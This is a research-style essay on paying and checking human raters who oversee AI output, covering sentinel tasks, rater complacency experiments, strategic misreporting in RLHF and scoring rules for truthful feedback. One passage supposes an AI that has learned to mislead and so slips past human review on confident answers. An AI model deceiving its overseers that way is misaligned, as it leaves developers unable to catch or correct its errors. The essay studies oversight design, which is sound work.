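If raters can recognise a sentinel before doing any work, they will check the sentinels and copy the assistant's suggestions on the rest. Yin and colleagues discuss two ways to prevent this. The developer can reuse old tasks on which the assistant made a genuine mistake that a person later corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited. The developer can also alter a good suggestion, for instance by moving the box that an image tool has drawn around a car. This is easy to do in bulk, but the errors may look different from the assistant's own.

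Sentinels can work without completely fooling raters. Yin and colleagues show that a rater's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary-looking task is a sentinel. Suppose 80% of sentinels show signs of clumsy editing and ordinary tasks never do. A rater who sees no such signs puts the chance of a sentinel at about 1% instead of 5%, and her effort on ordinary tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. Yin and colleagues tested a much milder case, in which this probability falls by only a fifth, and their scheme still did better than the alternatives.

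Some clues may do little harm. In proofreading, most of the work is finding the mistake, so a planted error can be easier to fix than a real one without weakening the rater's reason to read closely, as long as she has to read closely to find it. Planting errors in measurements is harder, because a careful rater may reasonably accept a figure the developer has changed only slightly, and a large change will be obvious to everyone.

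### Where do the known errors come from?

To plant an error, a developer must know that a suggestion is wrong, which is easier than knowing the answer to every task. A developer who can't verify a whole refund program can still delete the line that makes it ignore a second click, then show raters an assistant's report that refunds work correctly. In a debate, a sentinel could be a round in which the more persuasive side defends a claim the developer knows is false.

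But the developer can only plant mistakes it can think of, and it can only reuse an old mistake as a sentinel if someone caught it. Raters paid this way will learn to look for the kinds of error that people already find. Sentinels might keep a rater searching diligently for missing checks in code while the assistant makes a subtler mistake that neither she nor the developer understands. The bonus motivates effort, but effort of 0.5 catches half of the assistant's errors only if they are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

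Sentinels are hardest to make for the problems where developers want scalable oversight. For a novel mathematical argument or a plan for a year of research, the developer may have few past mistakes to reuse and no reliable way to make new ones. If the question is whether an experiment was worth running, experts may not even agree that a planted "mistake" is a mistake. Developers would have to put sentinels only in easier problems, and a rater who notices this has no reason to check the hard ones.

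### The sentinel experiments had no human raters

Yin and colleagues' scheme determines which items to send to raters, how often to plant an error and how much to pay. They tested it on answers to a Pew survey about messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, on protein structure data, and on Californians' incomes. It cost about 80% less than the alternatives to reach a given precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data.

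All the raters were simulated. A program assigned each one the effort that the equations predict, then corrected each of the assistant's mistakes with probability equal to that effort. In one variation, the simulated raters tried only 25–75% as hard as the developer expected, and the scheme still performed better.

These tests show how much a developer could save if people respond to a hidden bonus as they do in the model. They don't show whether real raters would respond at all, learn to spot the sentinels, or resent the deception. The simulated raters also never change a correct suggestion to a wrong one, a common mistake among people. If an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, a rater who catches half its errors corrects 5 answers in every 1,000. If she also wrongly overrules 1% of its correct suggestions, she spoils about 10, so the developer would get more accurate answers without her.

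### Do people slacken when the AI is confident?

In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI tool became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with a weaker tool or none, according to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a weaker effect. They paid people online to classify statements as true or false, and showed some of them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts. But this had only a small effect on the quality of what they found out for themselves, and they did better overall with the AI's assessment than without it.

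When the AI was confident, participants were also less accurate than the AI alone. A rational free-rider would have copied its answers and scored higher. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers came from combining their own view badly with the AI's.

The resulting advice is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a second round. Their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each of several conditions. The division of labour worked, about as well when people judged the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's assessment. This suggests that hiding the assessment could be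 a cheap alternative to sentinels, because raters can't copy a suggestion they don't see, although they could still get one from a tool other than the developer's.

The advice suits oversight less well than fact-checking. It depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, so that about 95% of the statements it rates as 95% likely to be true are true. If an AI is confidently wrong about something important, whether by accident or because it has learned to mislead, no person will see that case. Better models also leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best combination of person and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from people's responses to GPT-4o's assessments, without rerunning the experiment.

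Checking less can be sensible even for someone who cares only about the result. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a person who reads AI advice, decides how much more information to gather at her own expense, and then acts. They judge the advice by the quality of her final decision, ignoring what she spent, which is also how a developer judges a label. They prove that when there are only two possibilities, as with a true or false statement, advice never makes her decisions worse on average, even if she checks less. The proof assumes that she knows how reliable the advice is and uses it correctly.

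With three or more possibilities, advice can do harm. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor is deciding on a treatment that greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps mild ones and harms patients in a third group. Without advice, she puts the chances at 10%, 30% and 60%, respectively, and runs some tests before deciding. AI advice can make her sure enough to skip the tests, although their results would have led to better decisions on average. An evaluator of a long program is more like the doctor than the fact-checker, because the program can be wrong in many different ways.

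### When correcting the AI takes extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied 2,784 people from Prolific who each reviewed ten suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The task was to find a company's carbon dioxide emissions in a table from one of its reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, which let them control where the mistakes were. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to supply the correct figure, and whether they could earn a bonus for good performance.

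People who had to supply a correction flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

The result on corrections resembles the case of the rater who keeps quiet about a refund bug because objecting means unpaid paperwork. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants may have noticed an error and let it pass, while others may have looked less hard because finding one would only make more work for them. Yin and colleagues model finding and correcting an error as a single act, so their model can't distinguish between these two behaviors.

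Sentinels could help with the first group, and they should help more as the assistant improves, because a larger share of the errors raters find will be planted. Suppose again that 5% of tasks are sentinels with a bonus of 10, and that a rater has just found an error. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the error has about a 34% chance of being planted, so correcting it is worth about 3.40 to her. If the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, the chance is 84% and the correction is worth about 8.40.

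### Paying people to think for themselves

A developer could instead pay people for working without the AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a simple account of why people don't. Suppose a person earns γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working it out herself costs her λ in effort. She will accept the AI's answer whenever

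P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ / (γ + β)

If a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and thinking feels like losing 1.2 pence, the effort of thinking cancels out a 20-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own will therefore accept an AI answer that is only 60% likely to be right. Her choice is rational, and better information about the AI won't change it.

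To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people on Prolific to identify distorted pictures with AI help. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 pictures and saw how confident the AI was about each. They could accept its answer or choose to solve the picture themselves, which took longer. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment rules, all with the same maximum payout:

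| Payment rule | Pay per correct answer | Extra for solving it yourself | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | £0.06 | None | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Flat bonus | £0.03 | £0.03 | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | £0.03 | £0.06 when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but many still gave the same answer. Some of them must have looked at the picture and sincerely agreed with the AI. Others said they already agreed with the AI but chose to solve the picture themselves because that option paid more. A rule that rewards the appearance of independent work will encourage some of this behavior, because the developer can see which button a person pressed but not whether she thought about the picture.

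The targeted bonus looks better. On pictures that people tend to identify more accurately than the AI does, participants offered this bonus were 57.3% accurate, compared with 49.9% under the ordinary reward. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but that is hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. They report an overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, an effect that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Their method of weighting participants may have overstated the certainty. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answer are much larger, and 180 people are enough to establish them.

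A targeted bonus also depends on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. The bonus pays people to think about the cases the AI flags as uncertain, but gives them no extra reason to look for mistakes in its confident suggestions. Sentinels apply to confident suggestions too, so a developer could reasonably use both.

None of these experiments paid people for catching sentinels. Beck and colleagues' task would suit such a test because the researchers already know where every error is. They could pay some participants for accuracy and others for catching sentinels, and make either 10% or 1% of the ordinary suggestions wrong. If Yin and colleagues are right, people paid for accuracy will miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rare, but people paid for catching sentinels will not. The test would be expensive because, as in oversight itself, people must review many suggestions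 to find a few errors. At an error rate of 1%, participants under each payment rule would have to review 50,000 ordinary suggestions to encounter 500 real errors.

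## What happens when evaluators want to steer the model?

Bonuses and sentinel tasks give an evaluator a reason to look closely, but she may understand the output and still report something false because she cares how the model turns out. For example, she may want a chatbot to be blunter, or to speak well of her employer's products. She will then choose the labels that best steer the model toward what she wants, whether or not they match her opinion.

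### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medicines, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 9, and each prefers settings nearer to her ideal. If all three report honestly and the developer averages their reports, the result is 5. The middle rater can get her ideal setting by reporting 1 instead of 4, because the average of 2, 1 and 9 is 4.

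To get the average she wants, which is 4, the middle rater has to know or guess what the others will report, and they can adjust their reports too. Suppose the rater who wants 2 reports 0, and the rater who wants 9 reports 10. The middle rater then reports 2, which brings the average back to 4, and none of the three can do better by changing only her own report. A setting of 4 may be good, but all three reports the developer received are false.

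The developer could instead use the median, the middle of the three reports. With honest reports it is 4, which is what the middle rater wants. The rater who wants 2 can't lower it, because any report below 4 leaves it unchanged and a report above 4 raises it. The rater who wants 9 can change it only by reporting less than 4, which would lower it.

Under the median, no rater gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Such a rule is called strategyproof. Honesty is therefore best even for a rater who knows nothing about her colleagues. However, the median ignores how far apart the raters' ideals are, so if the third rater's ideal were 5 instead of 9, the result would still be 4.

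The example also relies on a single scale on which each person prefers settings closer to the one she likes best. A chatbot's behaviour varies in many ways, and raters may rank its possible replies in almost any order.

### How a rater can steer RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which several raters each want the final model to suit them. Each rater values a reply as a weighted sum of its features, using her own weights. The developer sees only her choices between pairs of replies, which follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer wants to maximise welfare, meaning the average value that the model has for the raters. A strategic rater labels pairs as if she had different weights.

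Two published training methods for raters with conflicting preferences turn out to be open to this. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights and looks for the behaviour with the highest total value, using cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example with two features, which might be brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth:

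| | Brevity | Warmth | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, the method chooses A. But the first rater can label as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her apparent value for A then falls to 0, the apparent total for A falls to 0.5, and the method chooses B, which she prefers. She has no real objection to warmth, but she pretends to have one because warmth makes A attractive to someone else.

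The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to make the worst-off rater as well off as possible. The same pretence works there, because a rater who seems to get nothing from A looks like the worst off.

In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the method choose a much worse reply. Suppose the method caps a rater's apparent value for a reply at 10. Of 100 raters, 99 value reply A at 0.1 and reply B at 0, while the last values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Only B has bullet points, and none of the raters care about them, but the last rater labels as if she valued them highly. B's apparent total is then 10 against 9.9 for A, so the method chooses B, whose true total is 0.01.

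One dishonest rater can outweigh 99 honest ones only if the honest raters' preferences are weak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values A at 0.1 more than B picks A only 52.5% of the time. If the 99 raters had valued A at 1 each, a single rater could not have outweighed them. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof, each honest rater's preference gets weaker as the number of raters grows, so one rater at full strength can always match the rest. The proof shows that these methods have no built-in protection against a dishonest rater, but not that one rater could ruin a typical training run.

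### Why strategyproof training can be so costly

A developer might insist on a strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters and no restrictions on their preferences, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is a third with three raters and 1% with a hundred. More data does not raise this limit, because it holds even if the developer knows exactly what each rater is reporting.

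The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem concerns voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do better by misstating her ranking. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, which is strategyproof because a voter can help her preferred option only by voting for it.

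Kleine Buening and colleagues recast an election as a training problem, with possible replies to a single prompt as the candidates and raters as the voters. Each rater values her favourite reply at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. Any training method then acts as a voting rule, since it takes in the raters' preferences and selects a reply. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either always follow one rater's preferences or only ever choose between the same two replies.

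Both can go badly wrong. Here rater 1 is the dictator:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reply Y | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 2.99 |
| Reply Z | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The method chooses X because rater 1 likes it very slightly more than Y. X yields about a third of the welfare that Y would have. A method that only chooses between X and Y would do well here, but it would fail if all three raters wanted Z.

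Letting chance decide doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and two-option rules. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. If the developer picks a rater at random and uses her favourite, the total value is about 1, while the shared second choice would have given 99. A two-option rule could select that second choice only if it were one of the two options, and the proof adds so many possible compromises that this becomes unlikely.

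These results are consistent with the median example. On a scale of caution, a rater whose ideal is 2 can't prefer 9 to 4, so many of the rankings the theorem depends on never occur. The bound of 1/k applies to a developer who assumes nothing about what raters might want, and a developer who can assume more may do better.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add assumptions and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. The developer first computes each rater's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make that rater's recorded choices most probable, and marks out a range of plausible weights around it. Next, the developer takes the median weight across raters for each feature, for every combination of weights within these ranges. The method is pessimistic because it then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable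 of these medians.

The main added assumption is that the model can vary each feature without affecting the others. The model then does best by making each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. This reduces a complicated choice among replies to a series of two-way choices, to which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply.

Suppose three raters give warmth the weights −2, 0.5 and 1. The average is about −0.17, so a developer who averaged the weights would train a cold chatbot. The rater at 0.5 could prevent this by labelling as if her weight were 2. If the developer used the median, 0.5, instead, the chatbot would be warm without her exaggerating, and the rater at −2 couldn't change that by exaggerating their dislike of warmth.

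With perfect knowledge of the weights that raters report, the method is exactly strategyproof. With real data it is only approximately so, because an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero and a rater may be able to exploit the error. The most she can gain is proportional to

κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. (This leaves out some slower-growing terms.) Quadrupling her comparisons halves the bound. The comparisons have to cover everything the model might do, and not just good behaviour, since a false report could push it anywhere.

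Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the welfare the developer gives up. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of raters, k, increases, and another grows as k × √(d / n), where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from rising, so the total number of comparisons increases eightfold.

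The shrinking term depends on the median getting closer to the average as the group grows. This happens if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but may not otherwise. If 70% of raters give warmth a weight of 1 and 30% give it −5, the average is −0.8 and the median is 1, however many raters there are. The method will make the chatbot warm even though the minority's dislike outweighs the majority's approval.

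The assumption that features are independent is also demanding, since a chatbot can't be as brief as possible and as thorough as possible in the same reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues' work is entirely theoretical, and they do not test how much protection remains when features constrain each other.

### Exaggeration when the developer pools labels

Ordinary RLHF is anonymous in that it pools the labels and ignores who gave them, so it doesn't estimate each rater's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues worked out how this affects a rater's incentives in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026). They too assume that raters value replies by weighted features, and they also assume that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model serves the raters, on average, exactly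 as well as if it picked a random rater for each question and copied her choice.

A rater who wants to steer the model gains by being more consistent than her preferences warrant. Suppose she prefers reply A to reply B by one point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks A about 73% of the time if she answers honestly. If she instead picks it every time and is one of 100 raters who share the work equally, A's share of the labels rises by 0.27 percentage points, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose A. She doesn't need to know anything about the other raters to do this. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that she always gains more by exaggerating more, so she has no optimal report.

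It is debatable whether a rater who always picks her favourite reply is lying. Her colleagues don't intend to pick the worse reply 27% of the time. If that randomness comes from inattention, she has followed the instructions better than they have, but if it comes from real doubt about which reply is better, she is claiming a certainty she doesn't have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when every rater always picks the reply she prefers, because raters then have no way to exaggerate their preferences.

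That reassuring result depends on the finished model choosing each reply in a pair about as often as the raters did. A developer may instead train the model to produce whichever reply the reward model scores highest overall. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues found in 2023 that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win, and that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

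For example, five raters compare every pair among replies A, B and C. Three of them rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. With honest labels, A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who prefer B falsely claim that C is better than A, A drops to six wins and B comes first with seven. Their labels are still consistent with each other, even though one is false and helped their preferred reply win.

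### Shifting weight towards accurate raters

A developer that later learns the right answers can reward accuracy directly. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a platform that repeatedly collects judgements from phone users, such as whether there is congestion on a certain road. Each worker reports a probability. The platform combines the reports, giving some workers more weight than others, and uses the result to train a language model. It finds out afterwards what the traffic was really like and adjusts each worker's weight:

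new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The squared error is the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there was congestion and 0 if there wasn't. The number α sets how fast weights fall. Everyone's weight falls over time, but an accurate worker's falls more slowly, so her share of the influence grows.

Whether a worker does best by reporting honestly depends on the exact form of the penalty. Hao and Duan describe a plausible rule that gives a worker a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60%, but 0.6 if she reports 80%. Under the squared-error rule, her expected error is 0.24 if she reports 60%, 0.28 if she reports 80% and 0.40 if she reports 100%, so the honest report is best.

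Several familiar alternatives fail this test. Some crowdsourcing systems estimate the truth from the workers' own answers, which rewards people for siding with the majority. Hedge, a standard algorithm that shrinks a worker's weight exponentially with each error, lets a worker with a strong opinion gain by overstating it. Taking the median gives workers no reason to lie, but it never learns to rely on the best worker.

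Hao and Duan prove that their platform's total squared error over T rounds with N workers exceeds that of the single most accurate worker by at most 3 × √(T × ln N / 2). With five workers, that limit averages about 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 over 50,000. If the platform makes mistakes in 5% of its checks, a worker's most profitable report is still within five percentage points of her real belief.

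In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on judgements, derived from radio measurements, about whether channels were busy. Neither test involved people who might try to game the weighting rule.

The scheme needs someone to find out the right answer. Hao and Duan get it from road sensors and radio records, and acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing platforms have no such source. The tasks that motivate scalable oversight usually have none either. Hao and Duan also assume that workers want weight or payment for its own sake. A rater who wants a particular kind of model might value weight only as a way to get that model, and answer honestly on questions the developer can check to gain more influence over the ones it can't.

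### What the raters have to know and want

These results describe rather different people:

| Rule or result | What raters want | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Median of a single setting | A setting near their own ideal | Nothing about the others |
| Worst-case manipulation in Kleine Buening and colleagues | A model that suits them | How training works and roughly what the others prefer |
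| Pessimistic median | A model that suits them, judged by known features | That honesty is close to their best choice |
| Exaggeration in Wojtowicz and colleagues | A model that suits them | That their labels influence training |
| Reweighting in Hao and Duan | More weight or payment | That the developer will check their answers later |

The methods also elicit different things. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a truthful rater reports what she wants from the AI system. A developer needs that information from a representative panel deciding a question of values, where Coyne would say that the raters have authority. But to find out whether a program has a bug, the developer needs to know what raters believe. Suppose a reviewer wants the model to call unsafe products safe because her bonus depends on a launch. A strategyproof rule lets her report that wish honestly, but the developer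 needs to know whether she believes the products are safe. Hao and Duan's rule does elicit beliefs, but only where the truth eventually becomes known.

Other proposals pay raters to be honest, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many real settings. Researchers also study how to train models that stay reliable when malicious raters corrupt some of the data. They assume that the corrupted share is limited, much as Irving assumes a limit on the fraction of questions that people get wrong.

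### How likely is strategic rating?

The simplest objection is that most raters have too little influence to bother steering the model. With 10,000 raters instead of 100, the rater who always picks A changes A's share of the labels by only 0.0027 percentage points. Someone paid by the task has more reason to focus on finishing tasks.

Many raters also don't know how their labels will be used. They may not know which company will use them, whether the work trains a model or tests one, or how the developer will combine their answers with other people's. A rater who can't tell whether "helpful" refers to company policy or her own opinion can hardly work out the best false report. Simple exaggeration is much easier, since she only has to guess that picking one kind of reply more often will make the model produce more like it.

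The theorems may be a poor guide to ordinary cases. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that classical guarantees usually concern the worst case and ignore what real data look like. The guarantees can therefore be "too pessimistic" and rule out methods that would work well in practice. An and Du add that they can also be too optimistic, because methods may fail badly when people adapt to them strategically.

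Wojtowicz and colleagues examined people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save) and chatbot replies, with 2,387 raters in the chatbot dataset. For each dataset, they calculated what would happen if the developer let randomly drawn raters decide, which is a strategyproof rule. In theory this rule can lose almost all the available welfare, but in these datasets it lost only a limited fraction, and less where people agreed more. On kidneys and food, people mostly differed in how strongly they felt rather than in which option they favoured. The calculations treat the recorded choices as sincere, so they don't measure how often people would try to manipulate a rule that isn't strategyproof.

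The 1/k bound looks most alarming for large groups, where each rater also has the least reason to misreport, so a developer with 10,000 raters can sensibly use a rule that isn't strategyproof. In a panel of five experts, however, the rater who always picks A moves A's share by more than five percentage points. Experts are also more likely to know how the developer will use their answers and to care about the result. Scalable oversight tends to reduce the number of raters, since debate is designed to need very few human judgements, and the outcome may depend on one judge's answer to one question.

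Raters who share a cause can influence the result even in a large panel. If 1,000 of 10,000 raters all exaggerate in the same way, they move the share by about 2.7 points. Each rater's effect is negligible, but people vote in national elections even though the same is true of each vote. On a single scale, the median resists this kind of coordination better than an average. Hao and Duan note that it is strategyproof even for groups, meaning that no set of raters can misreport together so that all of them gain. But the median can't correct for an overrepresented group, because its members' honest reports will move the median too.

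Direct evidence is scarce. None of the papers by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues, or Hao and Duan presents data on people who mislabelled outputs to change a model. Hao and Duan cite two behaviours from other settings. Weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over the final forecast. It could equally be caution, since people may mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, also lie in screening questions about their background or the devices they own to get access to better-paid tasks. This shows that crowdworkers will misreport, but their motive was money. The contractor who told Cox about sometimes picking the worst output on purpose is a closer example, but the contractor doubted that it made much difference and so was probably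 not trying to steer the model.

The labels alone would not reveal steering, since a false label can look just like a sincere one. A developer could learn more by telling some raters, chosen at random, that their labels will shape a model they will have to use, and telling the others that their labels are for a test and will then be deleted. If the first group gave more extreme or one-sided labels on the same pairs, that would suggest that some raters were trying to steer the model. But the first group might instead be taking more care, so the developer would need to include some pairs for which it already knew how careful raters would label them.

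## How can payments reward truthful feedback when nobody holds the answer?

A developer that wants to know what raters believe can try to set payments so that raters earn the most by reporting honestly. To do that, it has to compare each report with an answer it already has, an answer it will learn later or, if neither is available, the reports of other raters.

The same example works for all of these. Raters look for flaws in a chatbot's responses, and one response in ten is flawed. A careful rater sees a flaw in 80% of flawed responses and mistakenly sees one in 10% of sound responses. Of every 100 responses, she sees a flaw in 8 that are flawed and 9 that are not. When she sees a flaw, the chance that the response has one is 8 in 17, or 47%. When she sees none, the chance is about 2%.

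### Gold questions

If the developer knows the answers to some tasks, it can mix these gold questions in with the rest and pay a bonus for getting them right. It has to choose them carefully. If it picks them at random, 10% will be flawed, so a careful rater gets 89% right, while a rater who reports "no flaw" every time without reading gets 90%. If half the gold questions are flawed, the careful rater gets 85% and the lazy one 50%. Sentinel tasks, which reward raters for catching planted errors, work for the same reason.

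In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse how much a developer can learn from such questions. The developer cannot see the rater's effort, as in Yin and colleagues' model, so it estimates that effort from her answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

A rater can adjust her effort to the test, so adding gold questions doesn't make the result almost certain as quickly as it would if her effort were fixed. Suppose the bonus requires 80% of the gold answers to be right. With 100 gold questions, a rater who aims for 88% has about a 99% chance of passing. With 10,000, she can aim for 81% and have about the same chance. The developer can raise the pass mark to keep her effort up, but she will again aim just above it, where luck still matters. Liu and colleagues prove that with n gold questions,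 the variance of the result shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts it by a little more than half. The remaining uncertainty costs the developer money because the raters in the model dislike risk and need compensation for bearing it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions should have certain answers, because if thoughtful people split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer doesn't show carelessness. They also recommend that gold questions look like ordinary tasks and come from the same distribution, so that raters treat them the same way. As the chatbot example shows, this second recommendation has a limit when flaws are rare, because a rater who reports no flaws without looking will get most of the gold questions right. It suits Liu and colleagues' own setting better, since raters there compare two replies and no one answer is usually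 right.

They use a reward model's confidence to find suitable questions. On most of six public datasets, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time in the 10% of cases where it was most confident. They suggest that experts then check the selected questions, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred because raters can game a small set more easily. Raters who copy a chatbot's answers can probably also pass more easily when the questions are easy for a reward model.

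Liu and colleagues tried this with 90 people on Prolific, who each did nine tasks, including two gold questions. The gold questions were either realistic ones chosen this way or explicit instructions, such as "Please select the first option". People who got their gold questions right were more accurate on the other tasks than those who didn't. The difference was larger for the realistic questions, which therefore seem better at identifying careful raters. The experiment doesn't show that gold questions make anyone more careful, because it had no group without them. Someone choosing at random between two replies would also get both gold questions right a quarter of the time.

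### Answers that arrive later

Sometimes the developer will eventually learn the truth, for example when users report that a program crashed. In such cases, it can ask the rater for a probability beforehand and later score it with a proper scoring rule, under which she expects the best score if she reports what she believes. Witkowski (2015), in *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction*, traces these rules to Brier's work in 1950.

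The quadratic rule charges her the squared gap between her report and the outcome, as Hao and Duan's traffic platform does. Suppose she believes that the response is flawed with probability p, and reports r. If it turns out to be flawed she loses (1 − r)², and otherwise she loses r². Her expected loss is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if r = p. The squaring is essential. A rater who has seen a flaw believes p is 0.47. If the developer charged her the plain distance between report and outcome, she would expect to lose 0.50 by reporting 47% and only 0.47 by reporting 0%, so she would do best to deny the flaw.

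The developer doesn't have to check every response, because honesty remains the evaluator's best strategy even if checks are unlikely (Lehmann 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*). But if the developer checks only one response in 50, it has to multiply the stakes on that response by 50 to reward effort as strongly as it would by checking them all.

Raters also do best by reporting honestly whatever the other raters report, so the rule is strategyproof for raters who care only about their score. Lehmann therefore advises developers not to rely on comparisons between raters when they can verify reports directly.

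Some outcomes that people are asked to forecast would make their payment worthless. In one of Lehmann's examples, a manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for the forecast when the quarter ends. The forecaster does best by answering "zero", because she gets paid only if the firm survives. A rater who estimates the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe has much the same incentive.

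A rater's report can also affect the outcome. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) mention an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, and so can always make a negative rating come true. Similarly, a rater whose warning stops a release may prevent anyone from finding out whether she was right.

### Paying for agreement

If no answer will ever arrive, the developer can give the same response to two raters and pay them when their reports match. This is easy to explain, but it rewards raters for giving the answer they expect from others. A rater who has just seen a flaw expects an honest peer to report one with probability

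0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.43

She has a 43% chance of a match if she reports the flaw and a 57% chance if she keeps quiet. Once she realises that her peers face the same choice, she has even more reason to keep quiet.

Paying raters for agreement also discourages them from reporting expert knowledge. Lehmann describes a rater who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but doubts that others will. She can expect to earn more by writing "lynx". She might write the full name if the pool had enough specialists, but the developer would have to identify the specialists and match them with one another.

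### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution is peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts another rater's report. The rater still says only "flaw" or "no flaw". The developer uses her report to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen peer will report a flaw, which is 0.43 if she saw a flaw and 0.12 if she didn't. The developer then applies the quadratic rule to that probability, using the peer's actual report as the outcome.

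If the peer is honest, her expected losses are:

| What she saw | She reports "flaw" | She reports "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.245 | 0.343 |
| No flaw | 0.201 | 0.103 |

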